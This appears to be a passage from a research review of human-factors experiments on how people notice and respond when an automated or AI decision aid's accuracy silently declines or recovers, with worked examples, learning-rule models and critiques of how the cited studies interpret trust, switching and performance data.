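The aid's accuracy affected how often participants in the experiment by Holland and colleagues deferred to it, even though they never learned whether it was right. Their willingness to defer may have stayed the same, while only the mix of cases on which they disagreed with the aid changed.

Take an invented participant, Sam, whose numbers are purely illustrative. His first answer is right on 70% of the images. When he is wrong he tends to be unsure, so he gives way in 60% of the disagreements. When he is right he tends to be surer, and gives way in only 30%. He forms no opinion of the aid, and these two rates never change. If the aid's mistakes fall at random, this is what happens over 1,000 images at each of three levels of accuracy:

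| Aid's accuracy | Disagreements where Sam is right | Disagreements where Sam is wrong | Times he switches | Switch rate | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 150 | 105 + 90 = 195 | 39% | 685 |
| 90% | 70 | 270 | 21 + 162 = 183 | 54% | 841 |
| 100% | 0 | 300 | 0 + 180 = 180 | 60% | 880 |

Sam's switch rate rises by 21 points although he has learned nothing about the aid. He actually switches slightly fewer times. The overall rate is a weighted average of his two fixed rates:

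switch rate = w × 60% + (1 − w) × 30%

Here w is the share of disagreements in which Sam is wrong. With the 50% aid, w is 30%, because the aid contradicts him at random and he is usually right. With the 90% aid, w is 79%. A perfect aid contradicts him only when he is wrong, so w is 100%.

Holland and colleagues observed smaller changes than Sam's. For people who are right 70% of the time, w changes by 70 points between the 50% aid and the 100% aid. A ten-point change in the switch rate would therefore require people to be only about 14 points more likely to switch when they are wrong than when they are right, and a fifteen-point change would require a gap of about 21 points. Gaps of that size could easily arise if people are slightly less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones.

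This matters for any claim that reliance shifted without awareness. If a researcher asked Sam whether he had become more willing to follow the aid, he would correctly say no. His recorded switch rate would be higher, but his policy would be the same, so he would not have missed a change in it.

Performance is an even worse measure of reliance. Sam's final answers improve from 68.5% to 88% correct even though he treats the aid the same way throughout. So when performance rises and falls with an aid's accuracy, as it did in all three studies that covered the full range from 50% to 100%, this shows that people used the aid to some extent, but not that they used it more when it was more accurate. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) compared 127 people's performance with what an optimal strategy would have achieved, and found that people used diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids became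 more useful.

Holland and Neyedli noticed that performance followed the aid's accuracy more closely in the group whose aid started at 100%, and suggest that these people had become complacent and relied on it more. Tiredness could have the same effect, because if people do worse towards the end of 300 trials, their performance will fall further with a declining aid and rise less with an improving one.

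### Separating a change of mix from a change of policy

People may also have changed their policy. In an air traffic control task, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2023) found in *Automated decision aids* that less accurate aids (75%) had smaller effects on people's choices. Participants in the colour studies without feedback still had one clue to the aid's accuracy, which was how often it agreed with their own first answers. For Sam, agreement would rise from 50% with the coin-toss aid to 70% with the perfect one. Someone who picked up on this might become more willing to switch, with or without realising it.

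Holland and colleagues suggest instead that participants could not judge their own performance, and so relied on the aid whether or not their first answer was right. If that is literally true, people switched to the aid's answer equally often when they were right and when they were wrong. The share of disagreements in which the person was right would then not affect the switch rate, and the change they measured would have to be a change in people's readiness to follow the aid.

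The experiment's existing records could largely settle this. They include a first answer, a recommendation, a final answer and the correct answer for each trial. For each block, an analyst could take the trials where the recommendation differed from the first answer and calculate how often people switched, separately for right and wrong first answers. If people kept a fixed policy, both rates should stay level, and only the proportion of right and wrong first answers among these trials should change. If they became readier to follow a better aid, at least one of the rates should rise with the aid's accuracy.

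In a block of 50 trials, someone like Sam would correctly disagree with a 90% aid only three or four times, and never with the 100% aid. Pooling the 40 people in a group would give about 140 such disagreements at 90%, enough for a rough estimate.

A new experiment could do better by showing both groups the same set of images, with the same advice, at the same points in the session. Any difference in how often the groups changed their answers on those images would then have to come from the participants. Asking people how sure they are of each first answer would also show whether they yield to the advice at the same level of confidence as before.

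Even proof that people changed their policy for using the aid would not alone show that they were unaware of the change. None of the three colour studies reports asking people how often they had deferred to the aid, or whether the aid had changed.

### How large a decline people report

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which participants did have to report changes in accuracy. Sixty people each completed 12 scenarios, checking smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an aid. A training phase showed them how the aid performed at 75% or 90% accuracy. Over the next 100 trials, its accuracy either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without announcement. Participants checked the aid's outputs and pressed a "Failure" button when they judged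 that its accuracy had declined.

Tan and colleagues estimated how far an aid's accuracy must drop for people to have a 50% chance of reporting the change. After 100 trials, the required drop was 2.5 percentage points if the aid had started at 75% accuracy and 4.6 points if it had started at 90%. Higher starting accuracy seems to make people worse at noticing a decline.

The false alarms suggest instead that participants were better at distinguishing a small decline from no decline when the aid had started at 90%, but more reluctant to report one. According to the fitted model, a typical participant would report a decline in 31% of the unchanged scenarios that started at 75%, but in only 9% of those that started at 90%. For a real drop of five points, the figures are 68% and 55%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.0 for the 75% start and 1.5 for the 90% start. Tan and colleagues also think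 the higher threshold results from a more conservative standard for reporting. The greater sensitivity makes sense, because a five-point drop from 90% increases the number of mistakes by half, while the same drop from 75% increases it by only a fifth.

In the blue and orange studies, the aid's accuracy changed by ten points every 50 trials. In the scratch inspection task, participants had an even chance of reporting a drop of about ten points after 40 trials, or about seven points after 60. But those participants knew to watch for a decline, and they could inspect each screen themselves. Without feedback, participants in the blue and orange studies could check the aid only against their own uncertain judgement of an image that was 51% one colour and 49% the other.

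## Estimating an aid's accuracy after every decision

In the colour studies, people rated how far they could trust the aid, and their ratings did not reliably follow its accuracy even when they had outcome feedback. Asking how often the aid is right is a more direct test. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which the aid's accuracy changed without warning and people estimated it after every decision. A companion paper reports a third, similar experiment. The three experiments included 260 students at the University of Western Australia.

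In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) later used the data from all three experiments to compare theories of how people form these estimates. They left out 20 students who did not seem to be engaging with the question, for example because they answered 0%, 50% or 100% many times in a row.

### Classifying ships

Each ship appeared as a white circle on a chart. The student used a set of rules to put it into one of six classes, such as cargo vessel, and said how confident they were. The aid then recommended a class, which the student could accept or reject. The next screen showed the right answer, the student's answer and the aid's answer, along with the question, "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?"

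Students answered on a slider from 0 to 100. It returned to 50 before each new estimate, so they had to move it to give any other answer. In other experiments, people may repeat an old rating by leaving the slider where it is.

The aid's accuracy changed as follows:

| Experiment | Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (120 decisions) | High start | 90% for 40 decisions, then 75% for 80 |
| 1 | Low start | 60% for 40 decisions, then 75% for 80 |
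| 2 (160 decisions) | Constant | 75% throughout |
| 2 | Start high | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 decisions each |
| 2 | Start low | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 decisions each |
| 3 (160 decisions) | Small drop | 90% for 40 decisions, 70% for 40, then 90% for 80 |
| 3 | Medium drop | The same, but with a drop to 50% |
| 3 | Large drop | The same, but with a drop to 30% |

Only the students in the third experiment had any information about the aid beforehand. The experimenters told them that its past record indicated 90% accuracy, but not that its accuracy would change.

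The changes were easier to see than they would be with a real tool, because the experimenters fixed the number of mistakes in each batch of eight or ten ships. In the small-drop group, the aid made exactly one mistake in every ten ships, then three in every ten for four batches, then one again, so a student who kept count would have had little doubt that the aid's accuracy had changed.

### Estimates that lag and swing

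On average, the estimates moved towards the aid's true accuracy, but they lagged behind it and never fully reached it. They also swung up when the aid had just been right and down when it had just been wrong, which psychologists call a recency effect.

These swings did not help the students predict the next answer. Because each batch had a fixed number of mistakes, one mistake made another in the same batch less likely. If a batch of ten contained a single mistake, the aid was certain to be right on every ship after the mistake. The students had no way of knowing this, and in many real settings a recent mistake is a reason to expect more.

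The question's wording may have exaggerated the swings. It asked about the next classification, so a student who believes mistakes come in streaks could give a low answer after a mistake without thinking the aid had become less accurate overall. Asking how many of the last 20 recommendations were right would have avoided this.

The way the estimates were measured also partly explains why they fell short of the true accuracy. In Strickland and colleagues' fitted model, a typical student's answers vary around their underlying belief with a standard deviation of about 14 points. Because the slider stops at 100, someone who believed the aid was right 90% of the time would report about 84% on average. Strickland and colleagues note that the slider's starting position at 50 may have pulled high estimates down further.

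Other researchers have also found that people underestimate an aid's accuracy. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* attributes this to a belief that machines should be perfect, which leads people to give each mistake too much weight. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI system was right 80% of the time when it recommended "under 21", but participants' estimates of that figure averaged 58% in one group and 62% in another. The researchers collected these estimates after the experiment, so they did not depend on a slider that participants had to reset after every decision.

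### Whether acceptance followed the estimates

Students accepted advice more often when they rated the aid's accuracy above their confidence in their own classifications. Acceptance therefore matched the estimates only when these were compared with self-confidence, which Lee and See had also identified as a factor in reliance. A student who thinks the aid is right on 70% of ships may sensibly accept its advice on a difficult ship and reject it on an easy one.

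Hutchinson and colleagues found that a period of low accuracy made students' estimates of the aid's accuracy diverge from their acceptance rates. It also lowered their later estimates, even after the aid had become accurate again.

One possible reason for the divergence is that acceptance depends on the current recommendation, while an estimate of accuracy depends on the aid's record. Suppose a student classifies 80% of ships correctly and always gives way in half of all disagreements. Like Sam, the invented participant in the colour task, this student never becomes more or less ready to give way. If recommendations that match the student's own answer count as accepted, and wrong answers fall evenly among the other five classes, the student accepts about 86% of recommendations from a 90% accurate aid and about 63% from a 30% accurate one. When the aid returns to 90%, acceptance immediately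 returns to about 86%, because the recommendations look right again. The student's estimate of the aid's accuracy may take dozens of decisions to recover.

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) proposes that trust ratings and reliance come from the same source. The paper models a task in which people searched aerial images for a target and chose between two kinds of help. An automated assistant gave an instant hint that was right 70% of the time, and a human commander gave a hint that was always right but took five seconds. In the model, a person stores each experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome. To make a new choice, the person blends the outcomes of similar past experiences, giving more weight to recent and frequent ones, and picks the option with the best expected result.

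The model's blended expectation was close to the ratings real participants gave the assistant, and the model also matched their choices. This is good evidence that one estimate can drive both ratings and choices when accuracy is steady. However, the assistant stayed 70% accurate throughout, whereas Hutchinson and colleagues found that stated trust and reliance diverged after a period of low accuracy.

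### The delta rule

The simplest learning theory that did well in the comparison by Strickland and colleagues is the delta rule, which psychologists use for many kinds of learning. After each decision, the person moves their estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

r_t = r_(t−1) + α(outcome − r_(t−1))

Here r_t is the estimate after decision t, and r_(t−1) is the estimate before it. The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves.

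With an α of 0.03, someone who estimates the aid's accuracy at 90% lowers the estimate by 2.7 percentage points after a mistake (0.03 × 0.90) and raises it by 0.3 points after a correct answer (0.03 × 0.10). The mistake has nine times the effect because it is further from what the person expected. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* found that an aid's failures changed people's trust more than its successes did. The delta rule would produce such a difference even with the same α for both.

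The rule also makes the person's estimate lag behind changes in the aid's accuracy. Suppose the accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. On average, the distance between the estimate and the new accuracy shrinks by 3% with each decision, so about 30% of it (0.97 to the power of 40) remains after 40 decisions. The person then estimates the aid's accuracy at about 62%, which is 12 points too high.

If accuracy then returns to 90%, the estimate rises at the same rate, reaching about 82% after 40 more decisions and 87% or 88% after 80. Slow learning alone would therefore leave estimates too low for some time after a period of low accuracy, as Hutchinson and colleagues observed. Some people may also hold past errors against the aid, but that isn't needed to explain the low estimates.

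### Adding a fast learner

A single learning rate, α, cannot easily explain both the slow drift and the sharp response to the latest outcome. For one mistake to lower an estimate from 90% to 75%, α must be about 0.17. At that rate, the influence of any outcome halves after about four decisions, so the estimate reflects very little of the aid's longer record. When Strickland and colleagues fitted the single-rate rule, it underestimated how strongly people reacted to the latest outcome. When they forced the rate higher to match that reaction, the rule fitted the longer trends badly.

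The version that fitted best overall runs two delta rules at once, one slow and one fast. The person normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold. A large gap suggests that the aid's accuracy has recently changed, which makes its older record less useful.

For the group in the second experiment that started with a 95% aid, the average fitted values were 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 0.30 for the threshold. Here is how someone with those values would respond to two mistakes followed by a correct answer, if both estimates started at 90%:

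| What the aid does | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap in points | Estimate reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 | 90% |
| Makes a mistake | 87.3% | 58.5% | 28.8 | 87% |
| Makes a second mistake | 84.7% | 38.0% | 46.7 | 38% |
| Gets one right | 85.1% | 59.7% | 25.4 | 85% |

The reported estimate falls by 49 points after the second mistake and recovers almost entirely after one correct answer. A single rating at the end of a session could therefore depend heavily on the last two or three outcomes.

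A strong reaction to two mistakes in a row is reasonable. If mistakes occur at random, an aid that is 90% accurate has a 1% chance of getting both of any two consecutive decisions wrong, compared with 25% for an aid that is 50% accurate. But an aid that stays 90% accurate still has about a 30% chance of making two mistakes in a row at least once in 40 decisions, so a person following this rule would often react to a decline that had not happened.

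The pattern in the example matters more than the exact numbers. After one mistake the gap is 28.8 points, just under the threshold. With the average values for the group whose aid stayed at 75% (0.01, 0.44 and 0.31), a single mistake would bring the reported estimate down to 50%. The lag also depends on the values. In the medium-drop group, whose aid did fall from 90% to 50%, the average slow rate was 0.02, so the slow estimate would reflect only about 55% of the fall after 40 decisions.

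### How the other theories did

Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models to each student's estimates and compared them with the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two-speed rule had the best total score in seven of the eight groups. It came second in the other group, which started with the 55% aid, because of one student with unusual answers. It also did best in a further analysis that allowed for people distorting probabilities when they report them.

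Individual students varied much more than this suggests. One model was clearly better than the rest for 83% of the students, or 198 people. The published percentages imply these numbers:

| Model | How a person arrives at an estimate | Students it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Two-speed delta rule | Uses the slow estimate unless the fast one is far away | 64 |
| No updating | Keeps the same estimate throughout, apart from random scatter | 40 |
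| Change points | Keeps an estimate until it looks wrong, then starts counting afresh | 30 |
| Single delta rule | Moves part of the way towards each outcome | 27 |
| One memory | Recalls one past outcome, usually a recent one, or the initial belief | 18 |
| Latest outcome or average | Uses one or the other, at random | 14 |
| Running average | Gives every past outcome equal weight | 4 |
| Matching sequences | Recalls what followed similar runs of outcomes | 1 |

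The two-speed rule was the best model for only a third of these students, though that was more than for any other model. The two delta rules together were best for a little under half. These results don't show that people in general learn an aid's accuracy by the two-speed rule.

The running average describes hardly anyone here, although it could explain much of the lasting effect of first impressions on trust in the colour studies. For experienced users, its estimates differ greatly from the delta learner's. Suppose an aid is right on 90% of 1,000 decisions and then on 50% of the next 40. Someone using a running average would still estimate its accuracy at about 88%, while the slow delta learner's estimate would have fallen to 62%. Strickland and colleagues point out that if people did use a running average, they could take a long time to notice that an attack had disabled a trusted system.

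Earlier research suggested that people were closer to the running average, but did not establish it. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) sorted participants into "Bayesian" decision makers, whose trust followed the robot's performance and then settled, people whose trust fluctuated, and people whose trust stayed low. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) found the same groups, with 91, 14 and 25 people respectively. But a delta learner's trust would also follow performance and then settle if the learning rate were low, so being in the "Bayesian" group does not show that a person gives old and new outcomes equal weight.

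### People whose estimates did not follow the aid

The no-updating model was meant as a baseline that any real theory of learning should beat. Yet it was the best description of one in five of the classified students. In the third experiment, the share depended on the size of the drop:

| Drop in accuracy | Students best described as not updating |
|---|---|
| 90% to 30% | 1 of 23 (4%) |
| 90% to 50% | 6 of 23 (26%) |
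| 90% to 70% | 9 of 19 (47%) |

The 47% is striking, but it represents nine people. Strickland and colleagues had already removed the students who seemed least engaged, so the most obvious kind of disengagement doesn't explain the figure.

The steady rise across the three groups suggests that many students in the small-drop group would have changed their estimates if the aid had got much worse, so the results don't show that half of all people never update. If not updating were a fixed trait, the groups should have had similar shares of students who never updated, apart from chance.

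Some students in the no-updating row may have changed their estimates a little. With 160 estimates, the scoring method adds a penalty of about five points for each extra parameter, so even the single delta rule is selected only if it fits noticeably better than a constant. A student who lowered their estimate by a few points during the drop could easily end up in the no-updating row if their estimates also scattered by ten or fifteen points. At this group's average slow learning rate of 0.01, the slow estimate would have fallen by only six or seven points in 40 decisions.

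The students also had a reason to keep their estimates near 90%, because the experimenters had told them that this was the aid's record. Someone who believed that could see three mistakes in ten and attribute them to bad luck. Strickland and colleagues suggest another explanation, that some participants were not trying to learn the aid's accuracy.

People are much better at noticing a decline when their job is to look for one. Tan and colleagues had participants press a button if the aid got worse. They did not test drops larger than ten points, but if their fitted curve holds for larger ones, a typical participant would have a chance well above 90% of reporting a fall from 90% to 70% within 40 trials. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and the curve may not extend that far, but it suggests that the students in the small-drop group had enough evidence to notice the change.

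Research on newer systems also includes people who don't update their accuracy estimates. *Learning to Trust* (2026) models how people convert an AI system's confidence scores into a perceived accuracy over 50 trials, and it separates learners from non-learners.

### A falling estimate is not the same as noticing a change

The students who did lower their estimates may not have known that the aid had changed, or that their own opinion had. The single delta rule uses only the current estimate and the latest outcome, and does not require remembering earlier estimates. Someone could therefore go from 90% to 62% in small steps over 40 decisions and sincerely say that they had always had doubts. Ruth, the claims handler, was in this position when she put her tool's accuracy at 72% and believed she had always thought so.

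Unlike the other models, the change-point model has people decide that something has changed. They keep their estimate until recent outcomes look too unlikely, then test whether adding a change point would explain the record better. If it would, they discard the outcomes before that point. They can also change their mind later and delete the last change point. This was the best model for 30 of the 198 students. In the group whose aid's accuracy went from 95% to 55% and back, the change-point model and the two-speed rule were each best for ten of the 27 students.

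The two-speed rule falls between these. Its threshold works as a simple alarm, but we can't tell from the estimates whether the person is aware of it going off. Strickland and colleagues suggest that the differences among students might reflect a mixture of deliberate, effortful learning and slower learning that people are less aware of. The data do not test this, because the students reported only a probability, not whether the aid had changed or how their current estimates compared with their earlier ones.

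Strickland and colleagues also did not model how an estimate turns into a decision to accept advice, which they leave to future research. So their results cannot show whether a student whose estimates stayed at 90% was rejecting more of the aid's recommendations.

### What asking every time may have done

Students in the experiments had unusually good conditions for noticing a change. They learned the correct answer after every decision, and on the same screen they had to judge how accurate the aid would be next time. Answering that question 160 times would have made it hard not to think about the aid's accuracy, and may also have affected whether they accepted its advice.

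The evidence that people updated their estimates late or not at all is therefore more convincing than the evidence that they learned. This happened even though the procedure kept drawing their attention to the aid's record, and frequent questions probably don't make people less likely to revise their estimates. The movement of their estimates towards the truth is weaker evidence about ordinary use, where nobody asks people how accurate the aid is and they may not find out whether it was right until months later, if at all.

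The delta rule gives a rough idea of how much slower learning might be when feedback is rare. Suppose Ruth finds out the correct answer for only one claim in ten, and learns from each at a rate of 0.03. If her tool's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, she would see just 20 outcomes over the next 200 claims and would still put its accuracy at about 81%. This assumes that she weights each outcome as the students did, which is uncertain, because rare feedback might make a bigger impression or be easier to forget.

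A heavy workload could make operators even slower to notice a change in an aid's accuracy. The students only classified ships, while control-room operators often handle several tasks at once. Strickland and colleagues expect that busy people may stop checking an aid's record and rely on their last opinion of it. They also suggest that experts with long experience of an aid may not revise their estimates until something goes seriously wrong, which would fit the change-point model better than most students' estimates did.

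A further experiment could measure the effect of asking people to estimate the aid's accuracy repeatedly. One group would give an estimate after every ship, while another would see the same ships, advice and feedback but give only one estimate, at the end of the drop. If the second group's estimates moved less, the repeated question would account for some of the learning that Hutchinson and colleagues found. Comparing how often each group switched to the aid's answer on the same ships would show whether the question also changed their reliance.

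## An image classifier that gets worse and then recovers

In one of the ship-classification experiments, students estimated the aid's accuracy after every decision as it fell and later returned to its old level. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, used a similar fall and recovery to study whether people notice worsening advice and whether telling them to stay sceptical improves their decisions. They asked about attitudes rather than accuracy. At five points, participants rated how much they trusted the AI's advice, distrusted it and had used it.

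### One session without advice and one with it

Of the 131 participants, 61 were students in a laboratory and 70 took part online. Some sorted abstract shapes into two types, using rules about colour, curvature and proportions that they had to learn from examples. The others judged whether pictures of faces, objects, landscapes and animals were photographs or AI-generated.

In the first session, participants judged 216 images without help. In the second, at least a day later, they judged the images again with advice that they believed came from an AI model. In fact, the experimenters' software produced the advice at random, with a set chance of being right:

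| Block (24 images each) | Chance that each recommendation was right | When participants gave ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 90% | After block 2 |
| 4 | 75% | After block 4 |
| 5 | 60% | No rating |
| 6 | 45% | After block 6 |
| 7 to 9 | 90% | After blocks 8 and 9 |

Participants did not know that the accuracy would change. Peters and Scharlau describe feedback only for the practice trials with the shapes, so participants had to judge the advice during the advised session by looking at the images.

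### How often people followed the advice

Participants accepted about 86% of the correct recommendations and 45% of the wrong ones. When a recommendation contradicted their answer from the first session, they switched to it 74% of the time if it was right and 35% if it was wrong.

These switch rates come from the article's breakdown by type of instruction. A table that combines both groups gives 26% and 65% instead, apparently because its "yes" and "no" columns are swapped. The combined figures are impossible because participants accepted correct advice 19,288 times, but it had matched their first answer only 14,969 times. They must have switched to correct advice at least 4,319 times, and the combined table has only 1,958 such switches.

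According to the published counts, people were right on 66% of the images in the first session and 79% in the second. The advice was right 80% of the time, so participants could have done just as well by copying it.

Even the corrected switch rates probably overstate the influence of the advice, because of the time between the two answers. In 1,907 cases, a participant's first answer was wrong and the later advice repeated the mistake. Participants still changed to the right answer in a third of these cases, which they can't have done by following the advice. They may have guessed differently the second time, or learned from the extra practice with the shapes before the second session. Some switches towards the advice would presumably also have happened without it. Holland and colleagues avoided this problem in the blue and orange task by asking for a first answer immediately before showing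 each recommendation.

### Performance fell and recovered with the advice

Peters and Scharlau used d′ to measure how well participants told the two kinds of image apart, not whether they noticed that the AI had changed. Participants' d′ was about 2.0 before the decline, 1.3 to 1.4 during the three bad blocks, and 2.0 again afterwards.

The researchers expected people to do better after the decline than before it, because seeing many mistakes might teach them to reject wrong advice. People did equally well in both periods, so the researchers concluded that people's use of the advice had stayed stable.

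Performance is weak evidence for that, as the example of Sam in the colour task showed. Suppose someone accepts 86% of correct advice and 45% of wrong advice throughout. If their mistakes fall equally on both kinds of image, their d′ will be about 1.9 when the advice is 90% accurate and between 1.2 and 1.3 during the bad blocks, when the advice averages 60% accuracy. So a person who never changed how they used the advice would show almost exactly the fall and recovery that Peters and Scharlau observed.

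Participants may still have become more cautious during the bad blocks, but the article gives switch rates only for the whole session.

### Did trust rise or fall?

Peters and Scharlau write in their abstract that trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse, but in the results and discussion they write that trust fell and distrust rose.

The printed statistics fit the abstract. Peters and Scharlau compared the rating after block 6 with the two earlier ones by giving it a weight of 2 and each of the others a weight of −1, so a positive coefficient means the rating after block 6 was higher. The coefficient is 0.17 for trust (95% interval 0.09 to 0.24) and −0.14 for distrust (−0.21 to −0.06). In the text, they interpret both coefficients the other way round. They do the same in an appendix on self-reported use, where they take a coefficient of 0.18 to mean a decrease.

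Their other accounts also disagree about whether trust rose or fell. In a conference abstract, *Is a distrust instruction helpful when interacting with a fallible AI?*, Peters reported that trust rose, and Peters and Scharlau used similar wording in the abstract held by their university's repository. But in his dissertation, *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and in *AI study shows*, Paderborn University's press release about the experiment, Peters says that trust fell.

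Most people would expect trust to fall when advice gets worse, and the researchers have seen the underlying data. The software may have stored the ratings in reverse, so that high numbers meant low trust. But people with higher trust scores also accepted more advice, which would be strange if all the scores were reversed.

The direction remains unresolved, but Peters and Scharlau have put their data in a public repository, and the average trust rating at each of the five points should settle it.

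### How far the ratings returned

Peters and Scharlau report no substantial change in ratings of trust or distrust between the bad blocks and the later good ones, although performance had recovered. They connect this with earlier findings that trust is easier to lose than to regain, but that explanation applies only if trust fell when the advice got worse.

Their evidence is a coefficient of 0.03 for trust, which they treat as the difference between the rating after block 6 and the last two ratings. It probably isn't that difference. The rating after block 6 has a weight of 2 in this comparison as well as in the earlier one, so both coefficients contribute to it. If the software used the weights as printed, the model's averages for the group with the sceptical instruction are:

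rating after block 6 = overall average + 2 × 0.17 + 2 × 0.03 = overall average + 0.40

rating after block 8 = overall average − 0.03

The two ratings therefore differ by 0.43 points, even though the coefficient is close to zero. The published intervals support this reading. The interval for the coefficient of 0.17 is about three quarters as wide as the interval for the change between the first two ratings, which is the ratio the printed weights would produce. If each coefficient were the weighted sum of the ratings, the ratio would be about 1.7.

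The same calculation for all three questions, averaged over the two instruction groups, gives the following distances from the first rating. They are in points on the seven-point scale and leave out the direction:

| Rating | After block 4 | After block 6 | After block 8 | After block 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Distrust | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Self-reported use | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

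On these figures, trust and distrust returned about two thirds of the way to their original levels, while self-reported use returned almost completely. As Peters and Scharlau say, trust and distrust did not fully return, but the remaining gap is only about a quarter of a point. A similar gap could appear if people's estimates of the aid's accuracy lag behind changes in its actual accuracy, as the students' estimates did in the ship task.

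Peters and Scharlau report that the drop to 75% had no clear effect on the ratings after block 4. By then, participants had seen only 24 images at the lower accuracy, with about six mistakes instead of the two or three expected at the earlier accuracy. The published test also seems to cover only the 61 people who received the sceptical instruction. Combining the two groups gives a shift in trust of about 0.2 points, with an interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.34. Trust therefore probably shifted slightly after block 4, though much less than after block 6.

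### Trust and distrust as separate ratings

Peters and Scharlau asked about both trust and distrust because of a theory from Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), who studied relationships in organisations. In this theory, trust and distrust are related but separate, and a person can have a good deal of both. Ruth, the claims handler, might rely on her tool for most claims because it is usually right, but still check every large payment because she is wary of its mistakes. On a single scale from distrust to trust, she would score somewhere in the middle, as would someone with no opinion.

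The experiment does not show whether this happens with AI advice. Participants who reported more trust generally reported less distrust, and the two ratings changed by almost the same amount over the session. Peters and Scharlau suggest that people may have answered the distrust question by reversing their answer about trust. They conclude that their results neither support nor contradict the theory. Even so, *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025), which Scharlau co-wrote, cites the experiment among research suggesting that trust and distrust can coexist.

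Peters still thinks the two are separate, citing analyses of longer questionnaires in which two dimensions fitted people's answers better than one. He and Scharlau used single questions to avoid interrupting participants five times with a full questionnaire.

### Telling people to stay sceptical

Before the advised session, all participants read that the AI was good at the task but could make mistakes. The experimenters told 70 of them to use its classifications. They told the other 61 to use the classifications but stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on them. This group also read that some mistakes might be obvious to a human, and that intuition was a useful guide to the rest.

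The sceptical instruction made almost no difference to how often people followed the advice:

| | Told to use the advice | Told to stay sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 46.0% | 44.2% |
| Switched to correct advice | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Switched to wrong advice | 34.8% | 34.3% |

Compared with the first session, d′ improved by 0.89 in the group told to use the advice and by 0.85 in the sceptical group. This difference is tiny, although Peters and Scharlau write in the abstract that the instruction to be sceptical worsened performance. They do find that the sceptical group benefited slightly less from correct advice. The sceptical instruction helped in only one of the four combinations of task and setting, the shapes task in the laboratory, and had the opposite effect on the same task online.

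Participants probably did not ignore the warning altogether, since those in the laboratory heard and read it and those online had to summarise it. Peters suggests that their experience of the advice then mattered more than what they had read beforehand. The warning was also only an instruction to be careful, and it gave participants no new way to recognise a mistake.

The result may not apply to warnings that people see while they work. Peters and Scharlau cite a chatbot experiment in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen reduced over-reliance. They propose testing repeated warnings, and Peters adds that researchers could compare warnings shown at random moments with warnings shown just before a mistake.

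### What participants knew about the change

Peters and Scharlau conclude that people notice when AI advice gets worse. Participants' ratings did change during the bad blocks, but that doesn't establish that they noticed a decline. Nobody asked them whether the AI had changed, or how often they thought it was right. Peters and Scharlau acknowledge that they never measured perceived accuracy, and recommend doing so.

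The advice also got worse in the same way for every participant, so the study has no group with steady advice to show how much ratings would drift anyway. Tiredness alone would not easily explain why the ratings moved back after block 6. But if trust really rose while the advice was getting worse, the ratings would be poor evidence that people had noticed the decline.

The question about use is more unusual because it asks people about their own behaviour. Self-reported use returned to its starting level, as performance did, but it is unclear whether it had fallen or risen during the bad blocks. Even if their habits had not changed, people would have agreed with the advice less often in those blocks, about 69% of the time compared with 81% when it was 90% accurate. If self-reported use fell, participants' reports followed this drop in agreement. If it rose, as the printed signs imply, they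 believed they were using the advice more while probably agreeing with it less.

An analyst could test this better with the existing data from each participant than with the published averages, by comparing the change in self-reported use between two ratings with the change in switch rate over the same blocks. People whose switch rate changed a lot while their reported use stayed the same may have changed their reliance without noticing, though a seven-point rating is too coarse to prove it.

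### Visual attention as a third measure

Someone might become suspicious of a recommendation without being able to say why, and still accept it. Neither a trust rating nor a record of decisions would reveal that suspicion. In *Assessing visual attention when distrusting AI decisions*, Peters had earlier described healthy distrust as a temporary state of greater attention and vigilance, and planned to measure it through people's visual attention.

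In *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) carried out the plan with similar abstract shapes. Participants saw two shapes with one label, "A" or "B", and were asked to imagine that the label came from an AI system. The label could be right for both shapes, for one or for neither. Each shape flickered briefly, and participants said which had flickered first. They then judged whether the label was right for each shape.

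The order judgements provide two measures. People who judge the order accurately even when the flickers are very close together in time have a high attentional capacity, which means they process visual events quickly. If they tend to see one shape flicker first even when both flicker at the same time, that shape has a greater attentional weight, which means it gets more than half of their attention.

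Peters and colleagues expected wrongly labelled shapes to attract more attention. Among 49 people, when only one shape in a pair was wrongly labelled, it received 50% of the attention. Capacity was about 112 events per second when both labels were right and 106 when both were wrong. The interval for the estimated difference of 6 ran from −2.1 to 14, so the evidence for any effect is weak. People whose capacity fell more were no better or worse at judging the labels.

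In an earlier experiment with 32 people, participants gave more attention to the shapes that were easier to classify, the opposite of what Peters and colleagues had predicted. The easier shapes in the main comparison were blue and the harder ones red, so the colours may have contributed to the difference.

Peters and colleagues conclude that neither measure clearly indicates healthy distrust. Peters also doubts that the method suits the question, because researchers normally use it to study simple visual differences, such as how much an object stands out. Whether a label is wrong depends instead on several features of a shape together.

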